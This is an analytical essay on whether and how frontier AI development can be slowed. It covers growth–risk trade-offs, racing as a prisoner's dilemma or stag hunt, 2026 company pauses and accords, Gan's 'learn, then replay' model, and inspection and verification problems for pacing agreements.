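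On Jones's numbers, this insurance could be well worth having. At present incomes, each percentage point of yearly extinction risk cancels six points of growth. In the first year, it is therefore worth giving up one point of growth to remove more than a sixth of a percentage point of risk. Suppose the insurance cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%. The planner with a risk aversion of 2 would then use AI for about 28 years instead of 4.5. People would end up 13 times as rich instead of 1.6 times, and the total chance of extinction would fall from about 4% to 3%.

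A smaller improvement could leave the total risk slightly higher. If the insurance only halved the yearly risk, the same planner would use AI for about 11 years, and the total chance of extinction would be about 5%. People often respond to a safer technology by using more of it. The planner would still be better off, but someone who cared only about humanity's survival might prefer the original plan, which used AI for less time.

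For those who consider only people alive today, better safety methods would reduce both the wait and the danger. In Bostrom's table, when the initial risk is 50%, speeding up safety progress from 10% to 50% a year shortens the wait from 9.4 years to 3.9 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 3%.

Separating the medical benefits from the most dangerous systems would weaken the argument for taking a large risk to get superintelligence. If specialised tools and better trials halved the yearly death rate, fewer people would die during a delay. By the simple rule, people should then wait 15 years instead of 9, until the risk had fallen to 11%. Bostrom makes a similar point about treatments for ageing, which could make a delay of decades worthwhile even for people now alive.

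Someone who gives full weight to future generations would give up almost any amount of growth to reduce the risk. The others would need to know how much growth they would lose, and Amodei offered his figure of one percentage point only as an illustration. The loss could be much larger if the safety tax rises steeply for the most capable systems. Jones's planner would still give up five percentage points in the first year, but only if that removed more than five-sixths of the risk.

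## Can a slower course be held when others race?

A company or country that decides how much risk to accept may be unable to keep to its decision. If a developer slows down for safety, it may lose customers to a faster rival, along with income and influence it could have used to make AI safer. A few months later, a less careful company may release the capability that the developer held back.

Investment adds to the pressure to move fast. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them extending years into the future. The paper argues that investors who commit capital on this scale are betting on speed, so they won't let the companies slow down.

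In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) distinguishes two reasons why companies go too fast. Arriving first improves a company's chance of winning the market, and each company considers only its own share of the added risk, even though a catastrophe would hurt them all. In his illustrative scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts at nearly everything. A common rule that served their joint interest would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

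If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway, and the industry gets only part of the reduction. Because Gan set the strength of competition to make the companies race at the speed he assumed, his model offers an explanation for that speed but doesn't predict it.

Amodei thinks good practices can spread without a rule requiring them. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Thezvi likes this but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to race. The method probably works better for practices that companies can copy with little sacrifice than for slowing down.

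### Does racing pay?

The usual argument for countries to race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes it for two countries, A and B, that could each rush to build AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as the best people in every field. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
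| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This result depends only on how the payoffs are ranked.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong. Racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, and a safety test is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails it. Some of the dangers would remain even if every system were aligned. A country that feared falling hopelessly behind might attack first, and AI that could locate nuclear submarines would weaken nuclear deterrence. They therefore lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1.

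Winning may also bring less than its supporters expect. A small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. This lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. Countries that cooperate could also share safety methods and check each other's compliance, which raises the payoff from 3 to 5 when both hold back.

| Outcome for one country | Original payoff | After the first two changes | After all three |
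|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the argument depends on the last change. After the first two, a country still never does worse by racing, since it gets the same if its rival holds back and more if its rival races. After all three, each country does best by holding back, provided it trusts the other to do so too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Taking the numbers literally, if p is the chance that the rival holds back, a country should hold back when

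5p > 3p + (1 − p)

which is true when p is above one in three.

Supporters of racing reply that a rival's lead is dangerous. If an authoritarian government could use its lead to dominate the world permanently, 0 is too high a payoff for losing. If the payoff is −5 instead, a country should hold back only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will too. But a race that ends in human extinction may be worse than losing. If both racing has a lower payoff than losing, holding back is better whatever the rival does. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether losing is worse than both sides racing.

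Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. In 2025 they also denied that a race between countries had begun, partly because governments were investing little in frontier AI.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

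In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. One would expect this policy from a company that thought pausing while competitors continued would achieve little.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, so that people would have the option of gaining time. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

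Some companies slowed down anyway after that summer's security incidents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models again in September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compares the mood in August to a motor race under a caution flag, but notes that there was no formal agreement to slow down.

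Amodei's September essay on pacing proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry. Siegler reports that other AI leaders endorsed the proposal.

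Governments were less receptive. Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) reports that the US president rejected new guardrails. China called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

By the end of September, the US and China had taken a small step toward cooperation on AI. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after a summit between Trump and Xi, the US announced a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

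On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as a voluntary commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much from speeding up as before. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe in his scenario from 75% to about 54%, while a common limit on speed would lower it to 4%.

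Two proposals in November addressed speed. In one, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that leading developers agree not to take models beyond a set perplexity score until they can monitor them well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, gives scores of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models, where lower is better. Ordinary perplexity can't fall below 1, so these figures must use some other scale. Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify a first threshold, and no binding deal exists.

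In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on AI that helps build its successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before a new frontier model may help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

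Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and put new frontier releases on hold. It was pausing alone, even though it had dropped its promise to do so. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in a six-week delay.

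Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. This shows that a rival kept going, but it doesn't show that the rival gained from Anthropic's delay. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei's plan relies too heavily on the regulator and would let established companies write the rules. Pacing rules could well have that effect, particularly if only large companies can afford to comply.

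### How long could the leading country slow down?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that if the United States slows down, China is less likely than many people fear to continue at the same rate and overtake it. It puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. It compares them to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding behind the leader. They can train on the answers of American models, copy methods that others have shown to work, or steal secrets.

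On this view, slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. If American companies held their models back for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. Limiting American companies' computing power would use up part of their lead but probably not all of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, also argue that pacing American AI development would slow China, because the models it could copy or steal would be less capable and the algorithms worse.

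Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Under these assumptions, about 81% of the follower's progress at the start must come from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less to learn from the leader and must rely more on its own research.

That gives the leader roughly a year, far less than the many years Lifland thinks it would take to get the risk very low. Some slowdowns can even make things worse. In Gan's scenario, if the follower keeps racing, a monthly limit on risk in the leading country lowers the chance that this country causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. The limit delays the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, so a less careful follower can catch up then. A long delay before new models are allowed to help with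 research has the same effect. Amodei's proposed waiting period is a milder version of that rule, so the result may not apply to it.

### Learning first, then repeating the original path

Suppose a regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. Keeping both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026) asks when a regulator can make both promises without knowing this, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

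His model covers the same 18-month period of rapid progress. At full speed, developers use 50% of their computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and their total computing power doubles every six months. The monthly risk rate is

(danger of running the current model + danger of moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time S grows by about 0.69, the risk halves.

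Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would have a 94% chance of causing a catastrophe within a month. The ceiling allows about 5% a month for the whole industry, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times to get under it. In the scenario, each halving would take 2.9 months if all computing power went to safety, or about 17 months in total. The developers have 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months isn't enough, and no policy can both stay under the ceiling and limit the delay to 12 months.

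He then describes a policy called *learn, then replay*. For the first year, developers put all their computing power into safety and don't advance capability. By then they have four times as much computing power, so they can repeat the original path with an eighth of it instead of half and keep the rest on safety.

| Months | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12: learn | 0% | 100% | 0% |
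| 12 to 30: repeat the original path | 12.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| After 30 | 50% | 5% | 45% |

This version keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. If the research is as productive as assumed, the policy leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. At the 69% minimum, the policy leaves an 8% chance.

Customers lose only 13% of the value they would have received over five years, even though the policy gives them nothing for two and a half years. AI services become so much more valuable later that the first two years account for only about 7% of the five-year total. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, a shorter learning period would be enough, and customers would lose about 4%. That shorter period would leave an 8% chance of catastrophe even at full productivity.

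These figures are based on judgements rather than measurements. The 18 months, the 75% and the year's lead all come from the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the project's view that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Other forecasts of the risk are much lower. Surveys of AI researchers, for example, give medians of 5% to 10%.

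The result also depends on early safety research still protecting much stronger models. If half the knowledge it produced became useless as models grew stronger, the policy would need safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. If safety research achieved nothing, one slower policy in the scenario would add about five percentage points to the risk, because people would spend longer with each dangerous model.

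In this model, the rival is only a fixed deadline, so it can't speed up, steal an AI model or attract the customers who lost service. If the 12-month estimate is right, a real rival would have caught up by the end of the learning year. The model also assumes that developers obey the policy. A company that stopped serving customers for 30 months would almost certainly go bankrupt unless a government supported it, and its investors would know that in advance. Gan's policy is therefore more useful as evidence that early safety research can provide a lot of protection than as a plan that a company could follow.

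### What inspectors would have to check

Each rule for pacing requires inspectors to observe something different:

| Rule | What inspectors must observe |
|---|---|
| Pause in frontier development | That nobody is using computing power to train or improve models |
| Minimum shares of computing for customers and safety | What each company's computing power is really doing |
| Waiting period before a model helps with research | Which model researchers are using |
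| Ceiling on monthly risk | The risk itself, as outside experts estimate it |

A pause is probably the easiest of these to check, because frontier training needs large numbers of chips in large buildings. A minimum share for safety research is harder to check, since safety and capability research can look alike. A ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe limits what people care about most, but nobody knows how to measure that risk. Perplexity is much easier to measure, but better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. Companies would also probably need outside auditors before they trusted each other's figures.

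Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. *Who Can Say No?* points out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes similar checks for AI. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that inspections could also reveal secrets, so inspectors need methods that confirm compliance without exposing much else.

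An agreement also becomes harder to maintain as computing power grows. If one country cheats, the other needs time to notice and respond. In the example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. A follower that cheated two years later would need under six months, because a secret project would have far more computing power. Deterring cheating would then require more monitoring than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Gan estimates that the agreement could last about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Plan A calls for a five-year pause, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or some other improvement. A limit on new chips should help, since growth in computing power shortens the warning time.

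Some researchers suggest that countries could instead deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but they worry that if AI projects became hard to hack, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike.

### Models that anyone can run

Inspectors can visit a company's data centre, but not everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. A user can ignore a waiting period and use the model for AI research immediately. Frontier research still takes enormous computing power, so chip controls would limit what most of these users could do. The rule would be much less effective against a large company or a government with its own data centres.

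If a pause stopped the best closed models from improving, open-weight models would probably match them within a year, since they have recently lagged by four to seven months. People would have the same capabilities without the safeguards. The pause could still delay the next dangerous capability, particularly if open-weight developers depend on copying the leaders. But customers who wanted newer models might switch to a developer outside the agreement, giving it more money to continue.

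Openness could in principle reduce the pressure to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* argues that if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real releases fall well short of this. They come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Releasing a model's parameters may also reveal little about how the developer trained it. An open-weight release can therefore spread a dangerous capability while leaving its developer with almost as much reason to race as before.
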